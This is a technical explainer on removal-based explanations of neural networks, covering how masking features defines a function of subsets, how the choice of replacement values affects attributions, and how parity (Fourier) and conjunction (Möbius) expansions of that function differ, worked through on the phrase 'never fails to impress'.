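# Fourier and Polynomial Expansions over Feature Subsets in Removal-Based Explanations of Neural Networks

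## How removing features turns a network's output into a function of subsets

Removal-based explanation is a family of methods for finding which parts of an input a machine-learning model's output depends on. An analyst takes a single input, such as a film review or a chest X-ray, deletes parts of it, runs the model again and records how the output changes. The models are mostly neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of parameters adjusted during training to fit examples. These parameters are too numerous and interdependent for anyone to read the reason for an output directly from them, but removal-based methods only require the ability to run the network on altered inputs.

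Deleting one word at a time misses how words act together. In "never fails to impress", the word "fails" helps make the phrase positive, though it is negative on its own. Many methods therefore delete features in groups. Recording the network's output for every possible deletion gives a function that assigns one number to each subset of features. A Fourier or polynomial expansion writes any such function as a sum of simple terms.

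### Three choices that define a method

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 published methods that work by removing features and shows that three choices define each one: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it tracks, and how it summarises the results. The choices are independent, so any combination makes a method. A feature is any unit of the input that the method can remove, such as a word, a sentence, an image region or a column in a table. Occlusion, one of the simplest methods, sets a region of an image to zero, tracks the model's prediction and reports the drop for each region separately.

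LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is one of the two most widely used of the 26 removal-based methods. It removes various sets of features, records the network's output for each set, and fits an additive model to those outputs with one weight per feature. These weights are the explanation. For images, LIME removes a region by filling it with a default value such as grey.

SHAP scores each feature by its Shapley value, a quantity from cooperative game theory. This value is the change in output when the feature is added to a set of other features, averaged over all such sets with fixed weights. KernelSHAP, a practical implementation, estimates Shapley values by weighted regression on sampled subsets and replaces the removed features with values from other cases in the data.

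The choice of output to track can change the explanation. Suppose two features each add 2 to the log-odds of a class, starting from zero. Their effects add up on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, adding either feature first raises the output from 0.50 to 0.88, and adding the other raises it only to 0.98, so the two appear to overlap. Covert and colleagues list other options, including the model's error on one input and its average error over a whole dataset. Tracking the average error explains the model in general. The following sections concern a single number for a single input.

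### The value function

A network f takes an input u, which is divided into n features. A mask is a choice of which features are present and which are removed. For each set S of present features, the value function v(S) is the network's scalar output on the masked input. When S contains every feature, v(S) is the output on the original input, and v(∅) is the output with every feature removed. There are 2^n masks, which means eight for three features, just over a million for twenty, and about 10^30 for a hundred.

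A mask can be written in two numerical codes. In one, z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is removed. The other uses x_i = 2z_i − 1, which is +1 if the feature is present and −1 if it is removed. The codes carry the same information, but their products behave differently. A product of z_i's is zero if any of its features is removed, while a product of x_i's only changes sign each time another of its features is removed. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the −1/+1 code because it suits the Fourier expansion.

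Zhang and colleagues argue that describing features as on/off switches is exact for this family of methods, even though networks take real numbers as inputs, such as the brightness of a pixel. LIME, SHAP and related methods hold the input fixed and either keep or remove each feature, rather than moving it to an arbitrary real value. An input with n features therefore has only 2^n possible outcomes, and a table of them contains everything that such a method could observe about that input.

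I see no gap in this argument, but it covers only one input and one way of removing features. The table has no entry for a slightly darker pixel or for a synonym in place of a word. If removed features are replaced with random values, v has to be the average over the draws, since a single draw would give a different number each time.

This invented example, which later sections reuse, is small enough to show the whole function of subsets. A sentiment network scores the phrase "never fails to impress", and positive scores mean praise. The features are A = "never", B = "fails" and C = "impress"; the word "to" is not a feature.

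| Words present | z_A, z_B, z_C | x_A, x_B, x_C | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| never | 1, 0, 0 | +1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| fails | 0, 1, 0 | −1, +1, −1 | −3 |
| impress | 0, 0, 1 | −1, −1, +1 | 2 |
| never, fails | 1, 1, 0 | +1, +1, −1 | 2 |
| never, impress | 1, 0, 1 | +1, −1, +1 | −1 |
| fails, impress | 0, 1, 1 | −1, +1, +1 | −1 |
| never, fails, impress | 1, 1, 1 | +1, +1, +1 | 4 |

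Removing "never" from the full phrase lowers the score by 5, from 4 to −1. If "fails" is already missing, the same deletion raises the score by 3, from −1 to 2. "Never" therefore has no single effect. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time from the full input, would assign 5 to "never", 5 to "fails" and 2 to "impress", a total of 12 for a phrase that scores 4. Other summaries combine a feature's effects across many contexts, so their results depend on how each mask is weighted.

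### What counts as absent

So far the account has assumed that a feature can be absent, just as a player can stay out of a coalition in game theory, where the Shapley value comes from. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, point out that an input variable of a neural network has no such clear absent state. Most networks need a value in every position, so the analyst has to supply one for each removed feature.

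*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives many of the options a common form, in which v(S) is the average output when the features in S keep their values and the others are drawn from some distribution. For a fixed replacement, that distribution has a single value. In the table below, u_S stands for the features that remain.

| What replaces the removed features | v(S) |
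|---|---|
| Zero, or another default r such as grey or the average value | f(u_S, r) |
| A blurred copy of the removed part | f(u_S, blurred copy) |
| A mask token, a special symbol in place of each removed word | f(u_S, token) |
| Samples from the marginal distribution | average of f(u_S, R), with R from the data regardless of u_S |
| Samples from the conditional distribution | average of f(u_S, R), with R from cases that agree with u_S |

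These are different functions for the same network and input. They are guaranteed to agree only when every feature is present.

Blur is unusual among these removal methods because the replacement still depends on the removed values. Covert and colleagues require v(S) to ignore those values entirely, but blur violates this requirement because a large, smooth object such as a mountain remains visible. LIME's procedure for tabular data also violates it, though less obviously. It replaces a discrete value with a draw from all the *other* values, so the replacement carries information about the original.

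A two-feature example from Ren and colleagues shows how much the replacement values can matter. Let the network compute f(s, t) = w(s − 2)(t − 3) with w positive, and let the input be s = 3, t = 4, so the output is w. If the replacement values are 2 for s and 3 for t, the product is zero whenever either feature is missing, and each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5w. Now use 1 as the replacement for both. The full input still gives w, but v(∅) becomes 2w, v({s}) becomes −2w and v({t}) becomes −w. Although the network and the input are unchanged, the Shapley value of s is now −w and that of t is 0. In this example we can read from the formula which replacement values make the product zero, but no such formula is available for a trained network.

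### Inputs unlike anything in training

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains the cause of a problem with fixed replacements. The replacement must be a legal input value, so a region that the analyst has blacked out is identical to one that really is black. This is a practical problem for medical scans, which often contain black areas.

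A partly blacked-out image is also unlike the images on which the network trained, so the network's output may reflect the pattern of blacked-out regions more than the picture itself. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches of photographs and ran ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, on the results. With a quarter of each image blacked out, most predictions bore little relation to the original subject. When half was blacked out, the predictions were concentrated on a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

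*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows the same failure on a brain scan. The classifier detects the tumour in the full image, but masking unrelated regions changes its prediction to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. An explanation method that used these outputs would count the unrelated regions as evidence for the tumour.

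An older objection to using such outputs is that one can't tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this objection too weak. They argue that the cause is unambiguous for a single trained network, because replacing the features changed the prediction and there is no further cause to identify.

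Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data, and these explanations may not. Suppose someone trains the language model BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then explains a prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. That token never occurred in the sentiment training, so the output on it depends largely on the initial weights and training settings. In the notation above, v(∅) is then largely arbitrary, and every measured effect is a difference from it. I think the objection correctly places the fault in how people interpret the table of v. The table is still a correct record of the network's behaviour on 2^n inputs, most of them strange, but it is a mistake to read it as an account of what the network learned about language or tumours.

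### How much the choice changes explanations

Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight colours for the removed regions and compared the top-scoring regions for all 28 pairs of colours. These regions overlapped little more than those of random explanations. The researchers then deleted the top-scoring regions and measured how fast the prediction changed. It changed about equally fast whether they used explanations of the ResNet, explanations of another network or random ones, so this test gave no evidence that the ResNet's LIME scores were informative.

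More recent evidence on tabular data is milder. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in what replaces the removed features. The comparison used five datasets on financial and other risks and two kinds of model, logistic regression and an ensemble of decision trees, neither of which is a neural network. Sampling replacements jointly from the data and sampling each column separately gave similar rankings of features, while filling with zeros gave rankings that differed from those of the sampling methods.

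People noticed the differences. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, column-by-column sampling raised the odds that a participant called an explanation clear to about 1.5 times the average, while zeros lowered them to about 0.6 times. No version made participants' decisions more accurate.

To hold the computing procedure constant in these comparisons, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a model to produce each version's Shapley values in one pass. The top feature agreed with a slower reference calculation about 90% of the time for zero filling, but only 63% for conditional sampling, so approximation error may explain some of the conditional version's difference from the others.

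The Deletion metric, the usual test of explanations, can't settle which replacement is best, because computing it already requires choosing one. It replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest and gives a better score the faster the output falls. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet-50 and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They also proved that the problem arises even for a linear model, where replacing features with zero makes occlusion and several related methods optimal, whereas adding uniform noise makes methods based on the bare gradient optimal.

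Picard and colleagues also require a replacement to remove information and keep the image close to the network's training data. None of the existing replacements they tried did both. Most also gave an unsuitable v(∅), the output when every feature is replaced. The classifier should not confidently predict any class for such an image, but it still did.

### Repairs

Some networks allow something closer to real removal. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patch tokens, so an analyst can leave tokens out without replacing them. Jain and colleagues found that the predictions then stay the same, or at least sensible, with large parts of the image missing. Explanations also no longer vary with the fill colour, but only because there is no fill. The better evidence is that the transformer's own LIME explanations now beat random and borrowed ones in the deletion test.

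The remedy does not work for every architecture. Sridhar and colleagues report that the built-in handling of missing values in the tree-based model XGBoost made the skew worse on two medical datasets. Removing features from text is also complicated, because dropping a word shifts the position of every word after it.

Another solution is to train the network on masked inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy of every text with most of its words removed and its label unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and the networks became much more robust to removal. Jain and colleagues also reduced the problem in the ResNet by blacking out half the patches during training. However, the explanation then applies to the retrained network, so it does not explain decisions already made with the original one,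 such as a loan refusal.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a method that takes much less computation. It leaves the network unchanged and applies a fitted linear correction to its output scores. On their medical benchmarks, this often reduced the skew more than retraining did. They measure skew by how far the frequencies of the predicted classes shift under masking, and I would not rely on that measure alone. A classifier whose output never changed under masking would score perfectly, but its v would be constant, so there would be no feature effects to explain.

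Conditional sampling avoids unrealistic inputs by replacing removed features only with values that fit the remaining ones. Covert and colleagues argue that it is the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. A classifier trained on masked inputs with the usual cross-entropy loss learns to approximate the probability of each label given the remaining features. Averaging the original network's probabilities over conditional samples gives the same quantity if those probabilities are accurate.

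Conditioning on the remaining features requires a model of how every group of features depends on every other, which is hard to build when there are many features. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) reports a causal objection that conditioning is a mistake because removing a feature is an intervention, which should cut the tie between the replacement and the remaining features.

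Suppose a network returns its first input and ignores its second, and the two inputs are always equal in the data. Under conditional sampling, v with only the second feature present equals the full output, because the second feature determines the first. The second feature therefore gets credit even though the network doesn't use it. Marginal sampling gives it no credit, but has to combine values that never occur together. Conditional sampling makes sense for learning what information a feature carries about the outcome, but not for learning what the network computes.

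Ren and colleagues instead learn the replacement values. They describe the network's output as a sum of contributions from groups of features, where each contribution counts only when every feature in its group is present. They look for replacements that remove these contributions without creating new ones, and they measure how much survives or newly arises under masking, so lower scores are better. Average values were the best of the standard replacements on handwritten digits (0.30, against 1.17 for zeros) and the worst on small colour photographs (0.80, against 0.40 for conditional sampling). The learned values scored 0.22 on the digits and 0.12 on the photographs.

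The finding that no standard filling does best on both datasets is useful. The low scores of the learned values are weaker evidence, because the method looks for the replacements that give the simplest description. This builds some simplicity into v before it is measured, so a later finding that v has only a few important terms would partly reflect the choice of filling.

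## The parity basis: expanding the function in Fourier terms

Once an analyst has decided what replaces a removed feature, v is a fixed table of 2^n numbers. The table is hard to interpret because each row describes one mask, while people usually want to know how much a feature such as "never" matters, or whether its effect depends on another feature, such as "fails". A Fourier expansion turns the 2^n outputs into 2^n coefficients, one for each set of features, without losing information.

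### Parity terms and their inner product

For a set S of features, the parity term χ_S is the product of the ±1 codes x_i over every feature i in S. The product is +1 if an even number of features in S are absent and −1 otherwise. For the empty set, it equals 1 by convention. The term for "never" and "fails", x_A x_B, is +1 when both words are present or both are absent, and −1 when exactly one is absent.

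The inner product of two functions g and h of the mask is the average of their product over all masks:

⟨g, h⟩ = (1/2^n) Σ_x g(x) h(x)

The masks here are uniformly distributed, which is equivalent to keeping each feature independently with probability 1/2. Two functions are orthogonal if their inner product is zero.

Any two different parity terms are orthogonal. The proof starts from the fact that the product of two parity terms is also a parity term. A feature in both S and T contributes x_i² = 1, so χ_S χ_T is the parity term on the features in exactly one of the two sets. For example, x_A x_B times x_B x_C is x_A x_C.

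The remaining step is to average a single parity term χ_U over all masks. If U is empty, the term is always 1, so its average is 1. If U is not empty, choose any feature in it and pair each mask with the mask that differs only in that feature. The term has opposite signs on the two masks, so each pair sums to zero and the average is zero. Hence ⟨χ_S, χ_T⟩ is 1 if S = T and 0 otherwise, which is what "orthonormal" means.

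### Why every v has exactly one expansion

The functions on 2^n masks form a vector space of dimension 2^n, because each row of the table can take any value. There are also 2^n parity terms, one for each subset of the n features. They are linearly independent: if some weighted sum of them is zero on every mask, its inner product with χ_T is just the weight on χ_T, so that weight must be zero. A set of 2^n independent functions in a space of dimension 2^n is a basis, and every v therefore has exactly one expansion

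v(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x)

Taking the inner product of both sides with one parity term makes all the other terms vanish and leaves a formula for the Fourier coefficient:

f̂(S) = ⟨v, χ_S⟩ = the average of v(x) χ_S(x) over all 2^n masks

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2014) presents this standard argument, which assumes nothing about the network. Even a table of random numbers has an expansion, so having one is no evidence that a network is simple. Simplicity would mean that most of the coefficients are close to zero, which we can establish only by measuring them.

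The same space has many other bases. *A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube* (2008) gives a computer scientist's reason for preferring the parity basis, which is that parities have a simple computational meaning. That reason carries less weight in explanation, because few people would naturally describe a film review by whether an even number of its words is missing. The case for using the parity basis in explanation rests mainly on the algebra below.

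### Where the expansion comes from, and a namesake

Joseph Walsh introduced these functions in 1923, in a different notation, to compare them with sines and cosines. By O'Donnell's account, Muller was apparently the first to use the coefficients to study functions of bits, in 1954, when he classified the functions of four bits. The method became well known in the 1960s, then faded from theoretical computer science until Kahn, Kalai and Linial revived it in 1988. O'Donnell's textbook applies it to voting rules, circuits and learning algorithms.

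More recently, Zhang and colleagues applied the textbook's tools to removal-based explanations of classifiers, and *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expansion to explain the outputs of large language models.

The textbook mostly treats functions whose output is also +1 or −1, whereas v can be any real number. The expansion is the same, but the squared coefficients of v need not add up to 1, as they always do for a ±1-valued function.

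Papers also differ in sign and scale. Kang and colleagues encode a present feature as −1, which reverses the sign of every coefficient on an odd number of features. The appendix of *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) multiplies the average in the inner product by 2^n. A parity term's inner product with itself would then be 2^n, but the appendix later uses 1.

Some attribution papers use "Fourier" to mean the Fourier transform of signal processing, which is a more serious source of confusion. That transform expresses a sound or an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It acts on the input and depends on which samples or pixels are neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of a photograph changes its spectrum.

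The transform in this section acts on the network's *output*, as a function of which features are present. Each term corresponds to a set of features, which has no order or position, so renumbering the features only relabels the coefficients. Degree, the number of features in a term, is the counterpart of frequency. An analyst could combine this transform with the ordinary Fourier transform by splitting a recording into frequency bands, removing bands instead of words, and expanding v over the masks of bands.

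The two transforms share an algebraic structure. O'Donnell credits Vilenkin and Fine with observing, independently in the 1940s, that Walsh's functions are the characters of the group of bit strings. Characters are functions that turn a group's operation into multiplication, as complex waves do for shifts in time.

### The coefficients of the example

For "never fails to impress", the coefficient on "never" is the total score of the four masks that contain the word minus the total score of the four that don't, all divided by eight. The totals are 4 and −2, so f̂(A) = 6/8 = 0.75.

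Repeating this for each set takes about 2^n × 2^n operations. The fast Walsh–Hadamard transform needs only n × 2^n, because it handles one feature at a time. For each feature, it pairs the rows that differ only in that feature, then puts the sum of their two numbers in the row without the feature and the difference (with minus without) in the row with it. After the last feature, dividing every number by 2^n gives the coefficients.

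| Set S | v with only S present | After A ("never") | After B ("fails") | After C ("impress") | f̂(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| A | −1 | −1 | 4 | 6 | 0.75 |
| B | −3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.75 |
| AB | 2 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 1.75 |
| AC | −1 | −3 | 2 | −2 | −0.25 |
| BC | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| ABC | 4 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

The full expansion is therefore

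v = 0.25 + 0.75x_A + 0.25x_B + 0.75x_C + 1.75x_A x_B − 0.25x_A x_C + 0.25x_B x_C + 0.25x_A x_B x_C

On the full phrase, every x_i is +1, so the score is the sum of the coefficients, 4. Setting x_A to −1 removes "never" and lowers the score to −1, which again matches the original table.

For twenty features, the fast method takes about 21 million additions and subtractions, compared with about a trillion for the direct method. The main obstacle is usually running the network, because both methods need its output on all 2^n masks. With more than a few dozen features, the analyst has to estimate the coefficients from a sample of masks.

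### What a coefficient measures

The coefficient on the empty set is the mean output over all masks. It is easy to confuse with v(∅), the output when every feature is missing, but in the example the mean is 0.25 and v(∅) is 0.

The coefficient on one feature is half the average change in output when that feature joins a set of the others. To derive this, O'Donnell uses the discrete derivative, which is half the difference between v with feature i present and v with it absent:

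D_i v = ½ [v(with i) − v(without i)]

Applying D_i to the expansion deletes every term without x_i and removes the factor x_i from the rest. The only constant term left is f̂({i}), and all other terms average to zero, so f̂({i}) is the average of D_i v. The definition of D_i includes a factor of one half because x_i changes by 2 when it goes from −1 to +1. Adding "never" changes the score by −1, +5, −3 and +5 in its four contexts. The average change is 1.5, so the coefficient is half of that, 0.75.

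For a pair, the same step applies twice. The coefficient on {i, j} is a quarter of the average, over all sets of the other features, of

v(both) − v(only i) − v(only j) + v(neither)

This quantity is zero when the effects of the two features simply add up. For "never" and "fails" it is 6 without "impress" and 8 with it, so the average is 7 and the coefficient is 7/4 = 1.75. On average, adding "never" raises the score by 5 when "fails" is present and lowers it by 2 when "fails" is absent, a difference of 7. In general, a coefficient on k features is an average k-way difference divided by 2^k.

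Because these coefficients are averages over contexts, effects can cancel. Adding "fails" changes the score by −3, +3, −3 and +5 in the four contexts, but its coefficient is only 0.25.

The same can happen to pairs. One of O'Donnell's examples is the majority vote of three voters, which equals ½x_1 + ½x_2 + ½x_3 − ½x_1 x_2 x_3. It has no pair terms, yet any two voters interact. The pair's difference is −2 if the third votes +1, since either vote alone is then enough to win, and +2 if the third votes −1, since both votes are then needed. These average to zero, so the interaction appears only in the term on all three voters. A missing pair term therefore means that the two inputs don't interact on average, but they may still interact in particular contexts.

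The coefficient of 1.75 on "never" and "fails" means that the score is higher when the words are both present or both absent, because x_A x_B is +1 in either case. The conjunction terms, which are products of the z_i's, are nonzero only when all their words are present.

### Parseval's identity and the split of the variance

Substituting the expansion for both copies of v in ⟨v, v⟩ produces a product for every pair of sets. Orthonormality removes all of them except those that pair a set with itself, and what remains is Parseval's identity:

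average of v² over all masks = Σ_S f̂(S)²

In the example, the squared scores are 0, 1, 9, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 16, which average 4.5. The squared coefficients also add up to 4.5.

The variance of v is its average square minus the square of its mean, and the mean is f̂(∅). So the variance is the sum of f̂(S)² over the non-empty sets, with no part shared between sets. Here it is 4.5 − 0.0625 = 4.4375.

| Set | Degree | f̂(S)² | Share of variance |
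|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5625 | 12.7% |
| B | 1 | 0.0625 | 1.4% |
| C | 1 | 0.5625 | 12.7% |
| AB | 2 | 3.0625 | 69.0% |
| AC | 2 | 0.0625 | 1.4% |
| BC | 2 | 0.0625 | 1.4% |
| ABC | 3 | 0.0625 | 1.4% |

The pair "never fails" alone accounts for 69% of the variance. Together, the single features account for 27%, the pairs for 72% and the triple for about 1%.

Summing the squared coefficients for each feature recovers the effects that cancelled in the coefficient on "fails". O'Donnell defines the influence of feature i as the average of (D_i v)² and proves that it equals the sum of f̂(S)² over all sets S that contain i. The influence of "fails" is 3.25, or 73% of the variance, compared with 3.75 for "never" and 0.75 for "impress". The three influences sum to more than the variance because a pair's squared coefficient counts towards both of its features. "Fails" ranks last by single-feature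 coefficient but a close second by influence.

Parseval's identity also implies that small errors in the recorded values of v produce only small errors in the coefficients, because the coefficients' squared errors sum to the average squared error in v. Kang and colleagues give this as a reason for working in the parity basis.

### The best surrogate on a chosen list of terms

An explanation with 2^n terms is no easier to read than the table, so the analyst keeps a short list of sets, C, and offers a surrogate g that uses only those terms, with some coefficient c_S on each. The difference v − g has the coefficient f̂(S) − c_S for a set on the list and f̂(S) for any other set. Parseval's identity, applied to this difference, gives the surrogate's average squared error:

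average of (v − g)² = Σ_{S in C} (f̂(S) − c_S)² + Σ_{S not in C} f̂(S)²

The coefficients c_S affect only the sum over the listed sets, which reaches its minimum of zero when every c_S equals f̂(S). The best least-squares surrogate that uses only the listed sets is therefore the Fourier expansion with all other terms deleted, and its error is the sum of the squared deleted coefficients.

Zhang and colleagues judge an explanation by the sum over the listed sets, which they call the truthful gap. They call a surrogate truthful if this gap is zero. A truthful surrogate can still miss most of v, because the gap excludes everything outside the list. A complete assessment also requires the faithfulness R², the share of v's variance that the surrogate accounts for. If the list includes the constant term, the R² of a truncated expansion under uniform masks is the sum of the variance shares of the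 terms it keeps.

| Terms kept besides the constant | R² | Prediction for the full phrase (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.27 | 2 |
| AB | 0.69 | 2 |
| A, C, AB | 0.94 | 3.5 |
| All of degree 1 and 2 | 0.99 | 3.75 |
| All seven | 1 | 4 |

No linear surrogate of this network can exceed an R² of 0.27. Adding pairwise terms raises the limit to 0.99, and the remaining error, which comes from the missing triple term, has magnitude 0.25 on every mask. The error formula also implies that the best surrogate with a fixed number of terms keeps those with the largest absolute coefficients. Keeping the three largest gives an R² of 0.94, compared with 0.27 for the three single-word terms.

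"Best" means the lowest squared error averaged over all masks, and the input that the user asked about is only one of them. The linear surrogate predicts 2 for a phrase that scores 4. The result also assumes that masks are sampled uniformly. If features stay present with a probability other than 1/2, the parity terms are no longer orthonormal, and *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011) uses a basis due to Bahadur instead. Zhang and colleagues raise the same difficulty about LIME, whose sampling favours some masks.

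Under uniform masks, the kept coefficients also stay the same when the list grows, because each one is the average of v times its own parity term and does not depend on the other terms. The coefficient of "never" is 0.75 in the linear surrogate and is still 0.75 after the analyst adds the pair "never fails". Regression weights usually change when terms are added. If the analyst writes the same two surrogates with z_i instead of x_i, the weight on "never" is 1.5 in the linear one and −2 in the one with the pair, although each surrogate makes the same prediction on every mask in either code.

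## The conjunction basis, and how it differs from the parity basis

When the example's surrogates were written in the 0/1 code, the weight on "never" depended on which other terms were in the list. Many researchers accept that inconvenience because products of the z_i's are easier to interpret than products of the x_i's.

### Conjunction terms and their coefficients

The conjunction term for a set S is the product of z_i over every feature i in S. It equals 1 if all of those features are present and 0 if any is absent. For the empty set, it is 1 by convention. An expansion in these terms has the form

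v(z) = Σ_S m(S) Π_{i in S} z_i

If the present features form the set S, only the terms on subsets of S are nonzero, so

v(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} m(T)

This equation fixes the coefficients one at a time, starting from the smallest sets. The constant m(∅) is v(∅), and a single feature has m(A) = v(A) − v(∅). For a pair, subtracting what its subsets already contribute gives m(AB) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅). The general formula, known as inclusion and exclusion, is

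m(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

We can check this by replacing each v(T) with its own sum of coefficients. Every m(R) on a smaller set R then appears equally often with a plus sign and a minus sign, so only m(S) remains. Each step has one solution, so every v has exactly one expansion in conjunctions, as it does in parities.

For "never fails to impress", with A short for z_A and so on, the result is

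v = −A − 3B + 2C + 6AB − 2AC + 2ABC

"Never" and "fails" each lower the score on their own, and having both adds 6 to the sum of their separate effects. Deleting every term that contains A gives the score without "never", which is −3 + 2 = −1. In the parity expansion, removing "never" changes the sign of four terms instead.

Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) computed these coefficients in *Learning to Understand* for a BERT sentiment model, using the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". They found the same pattern, with strongly negative coefficients for "never" and "fails" and a strongly positive one for the pair. The whole sentence scored +0.98, and masking "never" lowered the score to −0.96.

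Mathematicians call m(S) a Möbius coefficient, and game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend. It measures what a coalition of players gains beyond the gains of all the smaller coalitions inside it. Ren, Zhou and colleagues trained the replacement values described earlier to remove these contributions.

For a set S of k features, m(S) is the k-way difference in the score with every other feature absent, whereas f̂(S) averages the same k-way difference over all contexts and divides by 2^k. "Fails" has m = −3 because adding it to an empty phrase lowers the score by 3, although its average effect over all contexts is slightly positive.

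The choice of context also affects how far an analyst can trust the coefficients. In a twenty-word review, the Möbius coefficient of one word depends only on the network's scores for that word alone and for no words at all. Both inputs are very unlike the training text. If Hase and colleagues are right, the empty-input score v(∅) may be largely arbitrary, yet it has a weight of magnitude 1 in every Möbius coefficient, compared with 1/2^n in a Fourier coefficient.

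### Converting one expansion into the other

Since z_i = (1 + x_i)/2, multiplying out the conjunction on a set T gives one parity term for every subset of T, each with the coefficient 1/2^|T|. Collecting the contributions to a given parity term gives

f̂(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} m(T) / 2^|T|

For "never" and "fails", this is 6/4 + 2/8 = 1.75, as before.

The reverse conversion substitutes x_i = 2z_i − 1 into each parity term. Each z_i brings a factor of 2 and each leftover feature brings a factor of −1, so

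m(S) = 2^|S| Σ_{T⊇S} (−1)^{|T|−|S|} f̂(T)

For the same pair, the formula gives 4 × (1.75 − 0.25) = 6.

*SPEX*, by Kang and colleagues, gives the second formula as (−2)^|S| times the plain sum of the coefficients F(T). The two versions agree because *SPEX* uses the opposite sign convention, which makes F(T) equal to (−1)^|T| f̂(T). Putting the example's coefficients into the *SPEX* formula without converting them first would give 8 for the pair instead of 6.

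### What the change of basis keeps and loses

Both conversions turn a term on T into terms on subsets of T, so a function of degree at most d in one basis also has degree at most d in the other. In the example, the best surrogate that uses all single features and pairs therefore has an R² of 0.99 in both bases. The two bases also give equal R² for any other list of sets that contains every subset of each set in it.

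The number of nonzero terms can change enormously.

| Function of d features | Conjunction terms | Parity terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate effects | d | d, plus a constant |
| 1 if all are present | 1 | 2^d, each of size 2^−d |
| 1 if at least one is present | 2^d − 1, each +1 or −1 | 2^d |
| +1 or −1 by parity | 2^d, with coefficients up to 2^d | 1 |

With ten features, the conjunction of all ten expands into 1,024 parity terms, each with a coefficient of about 0.001 in absolute value. The variance is spread evenly over the 1,023 non-constant terms, so the best linear surrogate has an R² of 10/1,023, or about 1%. Conversely, the parity of all ten features expands into 1,024 conjunctions whose absolute coefficients add up to 59,049, although the function takes only the values +1 and −1. A claim that a network's v is sparse is therefore incomplete unless it names the basis.

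Deleting a term also affects the prediction differently in the two bases. Dropping the triple from the example's conjunction expansion leaves the prediction exact on seven masks but wrong by 2 on the eighth, the full phrase the user asked about, for an R² of 0.89. Dropping the triple parity term produces a smaller error of equal size on all eight masks, which gives the R² of 0.99 above.

The parity deletion has the higher R² because parity terms are orthogonal and conjunctions are not. The average product of the conjunctions on S and T is 1/2^|S∪T|, which is never zero, so Parseval's identity fails. In the example, the squared Möbius coefficients sum to 58, while the average squared score is 4.5. A large m(S) therefore does not imply a large share of the variance.

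The best degree-limited surrogate in conjunctions comes from truncating in the parity basis and then converting, as Kang and colleagues show in *SPEX*. At degree 2 in the example, this gives the pair "never fails" a weight of 7. The pair's Möbius coefficient in v is 6, so the converted weight describes the surrogate rather than v.

### How errors in the outputs reach the coefficients

Suppose each recorded output contains an independent error with variance σ². The coefficient m(S) is a signed sum of 2^|S| outputs, and the variances of independent errors add regardless of the signs, so m(S) has variance 2^|S|σ². *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) derives this result in the same way. A Fourier coefficient computed from all masks is a signed average of 2^n outputs, so its variance is 2^n σ²/(2^n)² = σ²/2^n.

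Part of this gap is due to scale, because a Fourier coefficient on k features includes the factor 1/2^k. Multiplying by 2^k gives the average k-way difference, which is on the same scale as m(S) and has variance 4^k σ²/2^n. The table compares the two for an input with twenty features.

| Features in S | Variance of m(S) | Variance of the average difference, 2^k f̂(S) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2σ² | 0.000004σ² |
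| 2 | 4σ² | 0.00002σ² |
| 5 | 32σ² | 0.001σ² |
| 10 | 1,024σ² | σ² |
| 20 | 1,048,576σ² | 1,048,576σ² |

The remaining gap comes from averaging over contexts. It disappears when S contains all twenty features, because no features are left to vary.

The comparison also leaves out the number of network runs. The Fourier coefficient of a pair uses more than a million, while m(S) needs four. If every run had an independent error, an analyst could use the same million runs to repeat those four masks, and the variance would be the same for that pair. The practical advantage of the parity basis is that the same set of runs can be used to compute every coefficient.

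Most networks are deterministic, so repeating a mask usually gives the same output. Errors can still arise when the analyst draws replacement values at random. In sparse methods, "noise" also covers the many small coefficients that the surrogate leaves out.

The factor 2^|S| follows from assuming independent errors, and real networks need not follow it. Two masks that differ in one word probably produce similar errors, and an error that is the same on every mask cancels out of every m(S) except the constant. Evidence from networks is mixed. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that small changes to the input can produce completely different high-order conjunctions. By contrast, *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) reports a test in which small Gaussian noise was added to images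 and the median noise-to-signal ratio was about the same for conjunctions of every size. The paper's explanation is that the coefficients also grow with size.

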